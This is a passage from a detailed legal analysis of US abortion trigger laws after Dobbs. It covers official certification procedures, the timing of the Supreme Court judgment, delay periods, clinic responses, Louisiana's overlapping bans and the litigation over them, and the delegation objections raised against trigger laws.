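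In his email, Fellows also certified a 2019 law against abortions sought solely because the fetus has or may have Down syndrome. Unlike Utah's main ban, this law required him to draw an inference. It was to take effect once a court held that states may prohibit abortion before viability for that reason. *Dobbs* was not about patients' reasons, but Fellows concluded that a power to prohibit abortion at any time covers this case too. His logic seems sound, but a reluctant counsel could have insisted on a ruling about Down syndrome and left the law dormant for years.

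Mississippi and Missouri required a finding that it was "reasonably probable" that the ban would survive a legal challenge. Mississippi Attorney General Lynn Fitch made hers in one sentence. *Dobbs* had held that judges should assess abortion laws by rational-basis review, which upholds a law if it could reasonably serve a legitimate purpose, and she determined that the ban would probably pass this lenient test. She wrote that "the Court" would uphold the ban, having just used the same words for the US Supreme Court. This confirms the narrow reading of Mississippi's clause, under which nobody had to consider the state's own constitution.

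Such a forecast is hard to prove wrong. If an attorney general certifies that a ban will probably be upheld and a court later strikes it down, the forecast was not necessarily mistaken, because unlikely outcomes do occur. An attorney general who disliked the ban could decline to certify, citing doubts about its exceptions or wording, and would be just as hard to prove wrong. Missouri limited this freedom a little by requiring the forecast to hold "as a result" of the ruling, so an official could not rely on hopes about future cases.

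In Wyoming, Hill had to answer a narrower question, whether *Dobbs* "fully authorized" enforcement. She and Jerde wrote that other factors were "outside the scope" of the review. That is a fair reading of the act, which mentions only US Supreme Court decisions. But it meant that she could correctly clear a ban without considering the state constitution, and a Wyoming judge soon blocked the ban on state constitutional grounds.

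### If the official had refused, stalled or made a mistake

None of the six trigger laws specified what would happen if the official refused to certify. Courts can usually use a writ of mandamus to order officials to perform a clear legal duty, but they won't normally dictate a decision that the law leaves to an official's judgment. A court's power to compel certification therefore depends on whether the statute imposed a duty to certify.

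The officials described certification as a duty. In a news release, the Oklahoma Attorney General called it "his statutory duty", and the Press Register carried a statement that Fitch was "required to publish" her findings. The clauses are less clear, because they make the ban depend on a certification but do not order anyone to issue it. Supporters of the ban could have argued that the legislature wanted it to start when *Roe* fell and did not mean to let the attorney general block it. This argument is strong for Arkansas and Oklahoma after *Dobbs*, when the attorney general could honestly give only one answer. It is weaker for Mississippi, where a court would have had to order the attorney general to believe that something was probable.

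Idaho's legislators had written a clearer duty in 1973. Under their act, which Hazzard reprinted, the governor "shall, upon his determination that such an event has occurred, make a proclamation". This still leaves a gap, because the duty begins only after the governor personally determines that the event has occurred.

Wyoming's attorney general had an explicit duty and a deadline, so a court could probably have ordered Hill to report, though not to reach a particular conclusion. The governor had no explicit duty or deadline. The bill as introduced gave the power to certify to the attorney general alone. According to the Wyoming Legislature's *HB0092 Abortion prohibition-supreme court decision* (2022), senators moved that power to the governor on 10 March 2022, the day the bill passed, and inserted the words "the governor who may". Because "may" ordinarily gives permission, a governor who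 opposed the ban could probably have left it dormant indefinitely, although one could argue that "if applicable" leaves no real choice once the attorney general has reported favorably.

Missouri had the best protection against an official refusing to certify, because any one of the three certifiers could act alone. The drawback is that the most eager certifier decides. If the attorney general had thought a ruling too narrow but the governor had disagreed, the governor's proclamation would apparently have been enough, and the statute has no procedure for resolving the conflict.

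Read literally, most of the clauses start the ban when the official certifies the event, even if the certification is wrong. Mississippi's goes furthest, since it depends on publication of what the attorney general "has determined". The state could argue from this wording that judges may check only whether the official made and published the finding. Challengers could answer that a legislature that makes an event the condition must want the event to have happened. The challengers' position seems better, and the one direct test in 2022 supports it, since the North Dakota judge checked the certification against the statute, as Reed Smith reported. But that case concerned whether a document existed, and a judge would probably be more reluctant to overrule a forecast.

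The 2022 record provides little evidence about whether an official would refuse to certify, because nearly every certifier favored the ban. Hazzard wrote in December 2021 that "reliably pro-life elected officials" held all the certifying posts outside Utah. O'Connor was in fact appointed by Oklahoma's governor, but he was running for election the week after he certified (Cooper 2022, *Oklahoma's 'Trigger Law' Goes Into Effect, Banning Nearly All Abortions*). Fitch's office had just won *Dobbs*. Gordon called himself a "pro-life Governor" when he certified. The documents from Fellows and Hill and the letter from Fitch expressed no view of the policy.

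The same-day certifications show how fast the procedure can work when the official wants the law to take effect, but not how long a reluctant official could have stalled or whether a court would have intervened. Wyoming took 28 days even with a willing governor.

### Certification compared with a self-executing trigger

Certification has the advantage of producing a dated public document. The Oklahoma Attorney General's later guidance to prosecutors treated the 1910 ban as enforceable from the date of O'Connor's letter. Missouri prints "Effective - 24 Jun 2022" at the top of its ban, and the Wyoming Secretary of State's *General Information* page gives the date on which the new ban replaced the old limits. Idaho's heartbeat ban had no certifier, and lawyers were unsure for weeks whether a Georgia case had triggered it. Louisiana had no certifier either, and officials there made conflicting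 statements about which ban applied.

A certification also identifies the person responsible. Voters can punish an attorney general who certifies wrongly or refuses to certify, and opponents have a specific decision to challenge. The NACDL, an association of criminal defense lawyers, noted that nobody had sued over the Arkansas act while it awaited certification.

But a public date does not guarantee advance warning. The bans in Arkansas, Missouri, Oklahoma and Utah began as soon as an official certified that the event had happened. Arkansas clinics could at least learn of the 2 p.m. news conference beforehand. Mississippi and Wyoming gave people more time only because their legislators had added a delay period.

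The argument for a self-executing trigger is that no official can block it. According to The 19th, the bans in Kentucky, Louisiana and South Dakota took effect as soon as the Court posted its opinion online. This protection matters more the longer a law lies dormant, because its drafters cannot know who will hold office when the event occurs. Kentucky passed its trigger law in 2019. By June 2022 its governor was Andy Beshear, a Democrat who criticized the ban for having no exceptions for rape or incest. If Kentucky had copied Wyoming's procedure, the ban would have needed his certification to take effect.

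With a self-executing trigger, no official certifies the event, so doctors, prosecutors and eventually judges have to decide for themselves whether it has happened. That was easy on the day of *Dobbs* but would have been much harder after a partial ruling, when a certifier could at least have given everyone the same provisional answer.

Tennessee's law combined a self-executing trigger with an official announcement, the attorney general's notice to the state's code commission that the ban would begin on 25 August. The ban would have started even if he had withheld the notice. For an event that leaves a dated public record, this arrangement seems better than making the ban depend on an official's signature. But the announcement had no legal force, so a doctor who relied on a wrong date in it would have needed a court to excuse the mistake.

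## When the clock started and what people did while it ran

Kentucky's trigger ban began on the day of the *Dobbs* opinion and Tennessee's began 62 days later, although neither state needed an official to certify anything. Tennessee's statute set a thirty-day delay that started with the Supreme Court's judgment instead of its opinion. Idaho, North Dakota and Texas also tied their bans to the judgment. North Dakota's attorney general certified the ban without waiting for the judgment, and a judge had to decide whether the law allowed that.

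### Why the judgment comes weeks after the opinion

When the Court decides a case, its clerk releases the opinion and records who won by entering the judgment on the docket, the public list of filings and orders in the case. Weeks later, the clerk issues the judgment by sending a certified copy to the court the case came from, which for *Dobbs* was the Fifth Circuit. According to Reed Smith, this is usually a formality that lets the lower court close its file or carry out the ruling.

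The clerk waits so that the losing side can ask the justices to correct an error before the lower court acts on the ruling. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Rules of the Court* (2026) allow 25 days from the entry of the judgment to petition for a rehearing, and the same limit applied in 2022. The petition must state its grounds briefly, and a lawyer must certify that the client is acting in good faith and not for delay. The Court hears no oral argument on the petition. A majority of the justices must vote for a rehearing, and a justice who supported the original result must propose it.

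A state that ties its law to a judgment gives people in someone else's lawsuit some control over when the law starts. After *Dobbs*, Jackson Women's Health Organization, the Mississippi clinic that lost the case, could have held up the bans in four other states for a while by petitioning for a rehearing, because filing a petition normally stops the judgment from issuing until the Court has ruled on it. The petition would have had almost no chance, since five justices had voted to overrule *Roe* and the other four could not have granted a rehearing on their own. The clinic's lawyers would have had to certify that delay was not the aim. The rules also let the two sides agree on an earlier date for the judgment to issue, and a single justice may shorten or extend the wait.

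The length of the wait was hard to predict from the published rules. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Rules* (2013) set the wait at 25 days for cases from state courts and applied the same provisions to cases from federal courts. Lawyers still quoted that figure in 2022, which implied a judgment on about 19 July. The Hill's *Judge blocks North Dakota's trigger abortion ban* repeated it after the Court had issued the judgment.

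In practice the clerk took a week longer. Red River Women's Clinic's *Complaint*, which the Fargo clinic filed on 6 July, cited two other cases from that year, *Ramirez v. Collier* and *Hughes v. Northwestern University*, in which the judgment issued 32 days after the opinion. *Dobbs* also took 32 days, and the Court's current rules make that the standard wait. The extra week presumably allows time for a petition mailed on the last permitted day to reach the clerk. Recent dockets were therefore a better guide to when the bans would start than the rule at the time.

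### Counting to 25 August

On the day of the opinion, the Texas District and County Attorneys Association (TDCAA) warned its member prosecutors that the thirty days had not begun. TDCAA's *Elective abortions and criminal prosecution* (2022) also said that any case under the new law would probably involve litigation over when the law took effect, because the trigger was so unusual. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton issued an advisory the same day saying the ban was at least two months away, according to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Whole Woman's Health v. Paxton (Texas)*.

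The exact date, 25 August, became known only when the judgment issued on 26 July, thirty days earlier. Tennessee's attorney general, Herbert Slatery, announced it immediately in *U.S. Supreme Court Issues Judgment in Dobbs* (2022). A day later, the Texas Attorney General's *Updated Advisory on Texas Law Upon Reversal of Roe v. Wade* (2022) described the date as known "with certainty". For Idaho, where no announcement was required, Reed Smith's lawyers calculated the same date.

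During the 32 days before the judgment, people in these states could work out roughly the earliest date the bans might start, but not the actual date. If the clerk had kept to 25 days, the bans would have begun on 18 August, a week sooner. Clinics and hospitals had a fixed date to plan around only during the thirty days after the judgment.

The table shows how long after the opinion each ban with a delay period was due to start.

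| State | What started the count | Delay period | Ban due to start | Days after the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | Publication on 27 June | 10 days | 7 July | 13 |
| Wyoming | Certification on 22 July | 5 days | 27 July | 33 |
| North Dakota, first certification | Certification on 28 June | 30 days | 28 July | 34 |
| Idaho, Tennessee, Texas | Judgment on 26 July | 30 days | 25 August | 62 |
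| North Dakota, second certification | Certification on 27 July | 30 days | 26 August | 63 |

The delay period in a statute is a poor guide to how much time people had. Wyoming's was five days and Mississippi's was ten, but Wyoming's ban was due almost three weeks later because its five days began only after four weeks of waiting for officials to act.

Some published dates for North Dakota are one day early. Reed Smith gave 27 July for the original start and 25 August for the revised one. The attorney general gave 28 July in his first letter and later revised it to 26 August. The August date is easy to get wrong because 25 August is correct for the other three states, where the thirty days ran from the judgment itself. In North Dakota they ran from the certification of the judgment.

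### North Dakota's attorney general certifies too early

North Dakota's original trigger depended on a legal forecast that the legislative council had to approve. In 2019, House Bill 1546 replaced the forecast with a fact, so that the ban would begin thirty days after the attorney general certified to the council "the issuance of the judgment" in a Supreme Court decision that restored to states at least some authority to prohibit abortion.

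This amendment gave the attorney general less to decide, but it also postponed the earliest possible start. Under the 2007 wording, he could have made his forecast on the day of the opinion, and the ban could have begun as soon as the council approved it. Under the 2019 wording, he had to wait for the Supreme Court's clerk and then another thirty days. The legislators who voted for the change may not have known they were adding a month.

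Drew Wrigley, the attorney general in 2022, hand-delivered a letter to North Dakota's Legislative Council on the morning of 28 June (North Dakota Attorney General, *Attorney General Drew Wrigley Delivers Letter to ND Legislative Council*, 2022). He wrote that the preconditions for enforcing the ban "have been satisfied" and that it would take full effect on 28 July, the thirtieth day after the letter.

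Red River Women's Clinic, the only abortion clinic in the state, and its medical director, Kathryn Eggleston, sued on 6 July. They claimed that the ban violated the state constitution, a claim the courts considered later, and that Wrigley had certified too soon. The second claim relied on the wording of the 2019 amendment, which authorized Wrigley to certify the issuance of the judgment. The Supreme Court's docket for *Dobbs* did not yet show the entry "JUDGMENT ISSUED". The clinic acknowledged that the clerk had entered the judgment on 24 June, but argued that the Court's rules treat entry and issuance as separate steps. It argued that the judgment could not issue before the rehearing period ended on 19 July, so the letter of 28 June had no legal effect.

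North Dakota asked the judge to leave the July 28 date in place. The Associated Press reported in *North Dakota's lawyers say July 28 abortion ban should stick* that the state argued Wrigley had met the only condition, that the Supreme Court's ruling be clear. The Hill reported that the clinic's lawyers said he believed the Court signs its opinion and issues its judgment on the same date.

The state's position has some support in ordinary speech, where a court issues its judgment when it announces who has won. A legislature that wants to prohibit abortion also has no obvious reason to wait for a clerk in Washington to send a document to a court in New Orleans. Lower courts, too, act on Supreme Court opinions before the paperwork arrives. On 30 June, nearly four weeks before the *Dobbs* judgment issued, a federal court lifted an injunction against Kentucky's heartbeat ban after the clinic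 that had obtained the injunction moved to dismiss its own case. Lambert (2023) recounts this in an opinion for the Kentucky Supreme Court, *Daniel Cameron v. EMW Women's Surgical Center, P.S.C*.

But the clinic had the better reading of the statute. "Issuance of the judgment" has a technical meaning in Supreme Court practice, and the state's substitute, a clear ruling, appears nowhere in the amendment. Officials in other states had read similar words the same way. Paxton told Texans in June that the state's ban was two months away, even though he supported it and promised to do everything in his power to enforce the state's abortion laws. Slatery also waited for the judgment before notifying the commission that publishes Tennessee's code.

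On 27 July, the day before the ban was due to start, Judge Bruce Romanick of the Burleigh County District Court granted the clinic a temporary restraining order because Wrigley had "prematurely attempted to execute" the trigger. In the passage The Hill quoted, he reasoned that the justices could in rare cases still change their ruling during the rehearing period, so lower courts could not be sure it was final until they had the certified judgment. Bloomberg Law's *North Dakota's Abortion Ban Declaration Premature, Court Says* (2022) gave 26 July as the first day Wrigley could have certified.

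Romanick's point about finality explains why a legislature might choose the judgment as its trigger, but it is less convincing when applied to *Dobbs*, because a ruling with five firm votes was final for practical purposes on the day it came out. The text of the 2019 amendment was a stronger reason to rule for the clinic, and would have been enough even if rehearings did not exist.

The judgment had issued the day before the order, so Wrigley could correct his mistake at once. Kolpack (2022), in *Judge puts North Dakota abortion trigger law on hold*, reported that shortly after the ruling Wrigley was on his way to the legislative council's office with a second certification. The thirty days then started again, making 26 August the new date. Wrigley could have argued that his first letter became valid when the judgment issued, but he told The Hill that he was complying with the ruling.

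The order delayed the ban by 29 days from the date Wrigley had announced. The new date was only one day later than the earliest the statute allowed, because a certification on 26 July would have started the ban on 25 August. Certifying in June therefore gained the state nothing, and it created a risk for doctors. If the clinic had not sued, prosecutors might have brought felony charges over abortions performed in the four weeks after 28 July, and each defendant would have had to prove in court that the law was not yet in force.

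The second date did not hold either. On 25 August, Romanick blocked the ban again while he considered the constitutional claim.

### What the clinics did in the meantime

Kentucky's ban had no delay period. Between the opinion on 24 June and a judge's restraining order on 30 June, EMW Women's Surgical Center in Louisville turned away almost 200 patients who already had appointments. The trial judge relied on that number in deciding to block the ban, and Lambert repeated it in summarizing the decision. The opinion does not record how many of those patients later had an abortion in Kentucky or elsewhere. The number covers only one clinic, and Planned Parenthood's Louisville clinic, which joined the lawsuit, also reported canceling appointments, so the state total was probably higher.

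EMW provided abortion pills only up to ten weeks after a patient's last period, so a week's delay could leave some of these patients needing a surgical procedure instead. An obstetrician testifying for the clinics told the judge that the risks of abortion increase as pregnancy advances.

The clinics had informal warning, because a draft of the *Dobbs* opinion leaked to the press on 2 May, more than seven weeks before the ruling. EMW still had a full list of appointments on 24 June. Abortion had remained legal until the ruling, patients could not wait for the Court to decide, and a clinic had little reason to cancel appointments because of a ban that might start on an unknown date.

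Kentucky's clinics also stopped providing abortions at once, even though they argued in court that the statute did not give them fair notice of when it took effect. A mistake carried one to five years in prison, so it was rational for a doctor to assume the earliest possible date. When a statute's start date is unclear, cautious people will act as if it is already in force, whatever a court later decides.

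Paxton's June advisory also warned that Texas providers could face criminal liability immediately under the state's pre-*Roe* ban, even though the 62 days should have given clinics time to see patients who already had appointments. Whole Woman's Health stopped providing abortions at its four Texas clinics and resumed only after a judge temporarily blocked the old law on 28 June. Community Impact's *Judge blocks Texas pre-Roe abortion law temporarily resuming abortions for 2 weeks* (2022) quoted the network as saying it was "already contacting patients on our waiting lists". Its chief executive, Amy Hagstrom Miller, said staff were eager to reopen but reminded patients that they still needed two visits at least 24 hours apart and that the state's six-week limit still applied.

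The Texas clinics were hurrying to treat people during what they expected to be a short opening, as critics of a delay period would predict. But the opening came from a court order. The delay period had done little for these patients because an older abortion law could apply while it ran. A legislature that wants a delay to work has to make sure that no other statute on the subject applies during it.

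The Fargo clinic used the time to move. It had operated there since 1998, serving patients from the Dakotas and Minnesota, and performed abortions only about one day a week. Its owner, Tammi Kromenaker, had said the clinic would go to Moorhead, Minnesota, a few miles away, if the lawsuit did not stop the ban. Kolpack reported that she would not give an opening date. Planned Parenthood had offered to step in, and later said Kromenaker had assured it that service would not be interrupted.

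Under Wrigley's first certification, 27 July would have been the last day for procedures in Fargo. Destini Spaeth, who led a volunteer group that helps pay for abortions in North Dakota, welcomed the restraining order because "more time is what we need". KSL TV's *Judge puts hold on North Dakota trigger law banning abortion, again* (2022) included a similar assessment that the order had effectively given the clinic time to move. The Associated Press (2022) reported that the clinic had already moved its services to Moorhead by 25 August, when Romanick blocked the ban for the second time.

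The order probably prevented a gap in service, although the clinic might have moved by 28 July if forced to. At one clinic day a week, the extra 29 days allowed about four more days of appointments in Fargo. The lasting effect was that patients could keep seeing the same provider across the state line.

### Whether a delay is worth having

The case for a delay period is strongest for people who made plans while those plans were legal. Even a ten-day delay like Mississippi's would have let EMW see the patients booked for the week after *Dobbs*. The clinic could also have stopped taking new bookings and referred later patients to other states, instead of canceling everything in a day.

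Doctors outside abortion clinics need notice as well. In August, after the Fargo clinic had left, Romanick found that the ban would still affect physicians at regional hospitals, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Access Independent Health Services, Inc. v. Wrigley*. A hospital has to work out which emergencies fall under an exception and who makes that decision at night. In Texas, a doctor who performs a prohibited abortion can face a first-degree felony charge, a civil penalty of at least $100,000 for each violation, and the loss of their medical license.

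A delay also lets a court examine a law before anyone enforces it. Romanick issued his order three weeks after the clinic sued and one day before North Dakota's ban was due to start. Supporters of a ban may reasonably see this as a drawback, because the delay also gives opponents time to act, and the North Dakota lawsuit did keep the ban from ever starting. But a ban that begins at once is no safer from challenge. Kentucky's clinics sued three days after the ban there began, and a judge blocked it three days later, so patients and doctors had to adjust twice in a week.

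The main argument against a delay is that it permits what the legislature wants to stop. For legislators who believe that abortion ends a human life, thirty more days of legal abortion is a serious harm that no later enforcement can repair. A judge on Kentucky's Court of Appeals lifted the injunction there because abortions performed during the lawsuit could not be undone. The trial judge had found irreversible harm on the other side, since a woman who passes the legal time limit while waiting for a ruling can't get that time back. Both judges were ruling on an injunction, but the same disagreement applies to a delay period, and better drafting can't settle it.

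A more practical question for drafters is how much of the prohibited conduct people could fit into the interval. Clinics can provide only a limited number of abortions in that time. Only people who are already pregnant can use an appointment, so a thirty-day warning does not help those who become pregnant after it ends. The number of appointments depends on staff, on rules such as Texas's two-visit requirement, and on how often the clinic operates. But people can order abortion pills before they need them and keep them at home. Thirty days allow much more of the prohibited conduct when people can speed it up or stock up in advance.

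## Several bans triggered at once in Louisiana and other states

In Texas, an older ban had made the delay period of little use to clinics. In Louisiana, the *Dobbs* ruling met the conditions of three trigger bans at once, and state and local officials gave different accounts of which law was in force.

### Three bans with almost the same trigger

Two of the three bans were a week old when they were triggered. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 342* (2022), which became Act 545, created both. The House passed it 72 to 25 and the Senate gave final approval 29 to 4, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *SB342* (2022). Governor John Bel Edwards signed it on 17 June. June Medical Services, the Shreveport clinic that later sued, said it became law the next day.

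The act was partly meant to tidy up the state's abortion laws. The official summary, the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 545 (SB 342)* (2022), says the act repealed "duplicative, varying, and contradictory definitions". The act also reworded the 2006 trigger and added a clause naming *Dobbs*, which was redundant because the general wording already covered any decision overruling *Roe*. But it created two new crimes, each with its own copy of the trigger.

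| Ban | What it forbids | Prison term | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 ban, as amended | Ending a pregnancy at any stage | Up to 2 years | Up to $1,000 |
| 2022 ban | Abortion at any stage | 1 to 10 years | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| 15-week ban, also from 2022 | Abortion at 15 weeks or later | 1 to 15 years | $20,000 to $200,000 |

The penalties for the 2006 ban come from the challengers' reading of a confusing sentence. Under the amended text, the state prosecutes offenders "pursuant to the effective provisions" of the 2022 ban, but the offenders are subject to the penalties in a different section. A prosecutor could argue that the reference to the 2022 ban makes its ten-year maximum sentence apply. The challengers' reading is more natural because the sentence treats penalties separately, but it leaves the state with two maximum fines for the same act, one a hundred times the other.

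The 15-week ban seems to have been a fallback in case the Court upheld only Mississippi's 15-week limit. Act 545 required the state health secretary to read the final *Dobbs* decision and issue "whichever one" of two orders applied. One closed the clinics, and the other only stopped them from performing abortions from 15 weeks. This filled a gap in the 2006 ban, which did not specify what it would forbid after a partial ruling. The challengers called it inexplicable that the 15-week ban's trigger also covered a ruling that let the state "regulate" abortion, but a condition that is easier to meet makes sense for a fallback. However, the drafters failed to provide for the fallback to lapse if the Court went further, so a complete overruling of *Roe* triggered it too.

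Louisiana also had a dormant six-week ban, which depended on a federal appeals court upholding a Mississippi law. To handle overlap, its drafters wrote it to repeal itself "in favor of" the 2006 ban once a Supreme Court decision upheld the power to prohibit elective abortions. This condition is worded differently from the 2006 trigger, so a narrow ruling might have met only one of them, but the clause does specify which law survives.

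Act 545 has no such clause for the two bans that cover every stage of pregnancy. It provides only that laws setting different gestational ages do not conflict, which lets the 15-week ban stand beside a total ban. Its section on closing clinics lists the 2006 and 2022 bans as alternatives, joined by "or". An earlier version, which Bias (2022) summarized in *Digest SB 342 Reengrossed*, would have preserved older abortion laws that conflicted with newer ones, unless legislators expressly repealed them, but would not have ranked the bans.

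Act 545 provides that the definitions in a companion bill on abortion pills, the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 388* (2022), would be void if both became law. The drafters therefore knew how to rank competing texts, but they did not do so for prison terms.

### What officials said on 24 June

Attorney General Jeff Landry tweeted at 9:37 a.m. that Louisiana's "trigger law" was in effect. He did not say which one, and his press release linked to the 2006 text without the new amendments. At a press conference later that day, he said his office still had to go through the laws and asked for "a little time" to publish the details.

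At about noon Helena Moreno, the president of the New Orleans City Council, questioned whether the ban was in effect, arguing that Louisiana, unlike "virtually all other trigger states", had no certification procedure. Five other states also had none. The city's district attorney, Jason Williams, said it would not be "wise or prudent" to shift attention from violent crime to abortion, but he took no position on which ban applied.

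That evening the state health department wrote to the Shreveport clinic that the 2006 ban was in effect, along with "relevant provisions" of Act 545. But when Governor Edwards signed the act, he had described it as expanding the exceptions to the 2006 ban and had not mentioned any new bans.

June Medical Services collected these statements in its petition and made them sound more contradictory than they were. At one point it claimed Moreno had said that none of the bans was in effect, when she had only questioned whether they were. It also interpreted the health department's letter as referring to all three bans, though the letter did not say whether it meant all three. Landry and the department agreed that most abortions were now illegal, but neither told doctors which penalties and exceptions applied.

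Landry may have been right to link to the old text. Under Act 545, only the section on interpreting abortion laws took effect when the governor signed it, and the legislature's digest gives 1 August as the start date for everything else. On that reading, the two new bans and the revised 2006 trigger were not yet law on 24 June. The health department would then have been five weeks early, unless by "relevant provisions" it meant only the section on interpretation. The state could reply that each new ban was to take effect "immediately upon" a decision overruling *Roe*, which is more specific than a general start date, but a clause that is not yet in force probably cannot bring a ban into effect.

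In July the State Bond Commission withheld a $39 million line of credit for a New Orleans power plant project to "send a message" to city leaders who had said they would not enforce the ban, Cline (2022) reported in *Louisiana abortion 'trigger' ban again blocked by judge*. Edwards, a Democrat who opposes abortion, objected that this punished everyone in the area for a disagreement with a few officials.

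### The clinic's case and the state's answer

The Shreveport clinic sued on 27 June with its administrator and Medical Students for Choice, whose members train in abortion care. They argued that the three bans were too vague to enforce because nobody could tell which applied, and that the legislature had left others to decide when the law took effect. They did not deny that the state could now ban abortion.

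Their best example was a pregnancy in which the fetus cannot survive after birth. Act 545 excludes the removal of such a "medically futile" fetus from its definition of abortion, so the 2022 ban and the 15-week ban allow it. The 2006 ban forbids using any drug, instrument or procedure on a pregnant woman with the intent of ending the life of an unborn human being, and this prohibition does not use the word "abortion". A doctor could therefore comply with the 2022 ban and break the 2006 ban with the same procedure. The health department also had not yet issued the list of conditions that count as medically futile.

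The challengers also made a weaker complaint, that Act 545 left unclear when in pregnancy the ban begins to apply. The act defines pregnancy as beginning at "fertilization and implantation", which are separate events. The word "and" suggests that both must have happened, which is how Edwards read it. All three bans also exempt contraceptives, so the choice of reading would have affected few doctors.

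Landry responded, in a filing quoted by WGNO, that people of ordinary intelligence could tell what all three statutes forbid. He accused the challengers of "willfully misreading clear terms", according to WWNO's *Louisiana AG asks state Supreme Court to reinstate abortion ban* (2022). For most abortions he was right, because at least one ban clearly forbade them and none authorized them. The Louisiana Attorney General's Office's *Omnibus Opposition to Motions for Leave to File Brief* added in August that every ban requires an intent to end the life of an unborn child, so the bans did not target doctors treating patients in good faith. That requirement protects a doctor who treats a miscarriage, but not one who ends a pregnancy because of a fatal anomaly, since that doctor does have the intent.

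The difference in penalties helped the challengers less than they suggested, because criminal codes contain many overlapping offenses and courts generally let prosecutors choose among them. Two statutes are much harder to defend when the same conduct is a crime under one but not the other.

### On and off for six weeks

The bans became enforceable three times between 24 June and early August, and judges blocked them twice in between.

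| Date in 2022 | Event | Bans enforceable afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June | Supreme Court issues the *Dobbs* opinion | Yes |
| 27 June | Judge Robin Giarrusso in New Orleans issues a temporary restraining order | No |
| 8 July | Judge Ethel Simms Julien in New Orleans declines to extend it | Yes |
| 11 July | Judge Donald Johnson in Baton Rouge issues a new restraining order | No |
| 21 July | Johnson issues a preliminary injunction | No |
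| 29 July | Appeal court orders Johnson to let the state's appeal suspend the injunction | Yes, once Johnson complied |

Most of these changes had nothing to do with which ban applied. Landry asked the state's highest court to lift the first restraining order, and it declined on 6 July because the case was at too early a stage. Two justices would have taken it up, according to FindLaw's *June Medical Services, LLC v. Landry*. Julien let the order lapse because the challengers, whom Landry had accused of judge-shopping, had sued in New Orleans. State law required them to sue in the capital, Good Morning America reported. Johnson's first order gave no reasoning, according to Bloomberg Government's *Abortions in Louisiana Back On as State Court Blocks Trigger Ban*.

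Johnson did give reasons for the injunction of 21 July, writing that the medical students lacked "adequate notice if, or to what extent" they could keep assisting in abortions, and that they risked prosecution if they applied the laws incorrectly. Cline reported that the Shreveport clinic had kept providing abortions under Johnson's earlier temporary order, while the clinics in Baton Rouge and New Orleans had waited for the injunction before reopening.

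The injunction lasted less than two weeks because of a statute on appeals. In Louisiana, a suspensive appeal puts a judge's order on hold while a higher court reviews it, and a devolutive appeal leaves the order in force. Johnson allowed the state only a devolutive appeal. On 29 July, the Louisiana Court of Appeal, First Circuit, ordered him to grant a suspensive one because the statute provides for it whenever a judge blocks a state law (*June Medical Services, LLC v. Landry*, 2022). Landry's office said the statute was meant to keep a single trial judge from having the final word on whether a law is enforceable. Twenty-two law professors objected that suspending a preliminary injunction defeats its purpose, which is to prevent harm while a case is pending. They were right about the effect, but several precedents supported the state's position.

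In *June Medical Services v. Landry* (2022), a one-line order of 12 August, the Supreme Court of Louisiana denied the challengers' request to intervene. "Abortion remains illegal in Louisiana," Attorney General Landry said in a statement. The state medical licensing board had by then advised doctors, in its *Statement of Position* (2022), that Act 545 and the 2006 ban together prohibited almost all abortions, but it did not choose between the two laws.

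A year later the appeals court reversed the injunction. Judge Greene wrote in the Louisiana Court of Appeal, First Circuit's *Notice of Judgment and Disposition* (2023) that civil courts normally may not stop the state from enforcing criminal laws. For an exception, challengers must show that the statute clearly invades a property right, threatens irreparable injury, and is "manifestly" unconstitutional. The panel found that the challengers had not met the last requirement, because a judge at a preliminary hearing may not decide whether a statute is constitutional unless the parties agree to try that question then.

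This makes a preliminary injunction against a Louisiana criminal law very hard to get. Judge Holdridge wrote in his concurrence that challengers could either seek a full trial on the constitutional question or break the law and raise the question in their defense. The panel did not decide whether the bans were vague or which of them governed an abortion before 15 weeks. It treated 24 June as the day all three took effect, without discussing the digest's date of 1 August.

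### The 1925 ban in Texas

Texas had a similar problem, but the uncertainty there was about the weeks before the trigger law took effect. On 27 July Attorney General Ken Paxton repeated his June warning that the state's 1925 pre-*Roe* ban was already enforceable. Reed Smith pointed out that a Texas Supreme Court order temporarily allowed only civil enforcement of the old ban, so doctors risked lawsuits but not prosecution under it.

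The challengers, who had sued on the same day as the Louisiana clinic, argued that later Texas laws had repealed the 1925 ban by implication. An implied repeal happens when newer statutes and an older one cannot both stand, even if legislators never said they were repealing the older one. Texas had regulated abortion as a legal procedure for decades, and it is odd to regulate a crime. The best reply is that legislators had to allow abortion while *Roe* was in force, so their regulations are poor evidence that they had given up the ban. Courts are also reluctant to find that a legislature repealed a law without saying so. The state seems to have had the better argument about what legislators intended, but a clinic could not safely rely on either answer while the case was pending.

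### What a ranking clause would have settled

The usual rules for resolving conflicts between statutes would not have helped much in Louisiana. Under one rule, the later law prevails, but Act 545 both amended the 2006 ban and created the 2022 ban, so legislators plainly meant to keep both. Under another, the more specific law prevails, as Landry's office argued in the dispute over appeals. That rule might favor the 15-week ban for later abortions, but it gives no basis for choosing between two bans that both cover every stage.

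Act 545 could have made clear which ban applied by adding one sentence saying that the 2006 ban and the 15-week ban do not apply while the 2022 ban is enforceable. Doctors would have known that they faced one to ten years in prison and that the exception for fatal anomalies applied. Landry could have named a single statute on the morning of the ruling. The clinic might still have sued over the start date and the missing list of medical conditions, but it could not have cited the overlapping bans, which were its best example.

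Legislators may have wanted the overlap. Act 545 declares an intention to restrict abortion "to the fullest extent permitted by law", and a second ban is a useful backup if a judge strikes down the main one. A clause that ranks the bans can keep that backup if the ranking depends on whether the preferred law is enforceable, as Idaho's clause on its heartbeat penalties did.

The Texas trigger law needed to say whether the 1925 ban could be enforced before the new ban took effect. If legislators had kept the old ban enforceable, clinics would have known to stop providing abortions on 24 June. If they had suspended it, clinics could have kept seeing patients for the full 62 days until the new ban began.

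## Legal objections to the trigger itself

The Shreveport clinic also complained that legislators had left others to decide when the law took effect, which a ranking clause would not have fixed. Clinics in Kentucky pressed the same objection much further. Because it concerns the trigger rather than the ban, opponents could raise it against a dormant law on any subject. Legal scholars have added two more objections of this kind. One is that a trigger law was void from the day it passed, and the other is that it lets legislators escape responsibility for what they vote for.

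### Contingent laws since 1813

The clinics were making a delegation objection, the claim that a legislature has unlawfully handed its lawmaking power to another body. The usual reply is that a trigger law is contingent legislation. The legislature decides what the law will forbid, and a later fact or finding determines only whether and when it takes effect. Congress has written laws like this since the early republic, and the US Supreme Court upheld one in *The Brig Aurora* (1813).

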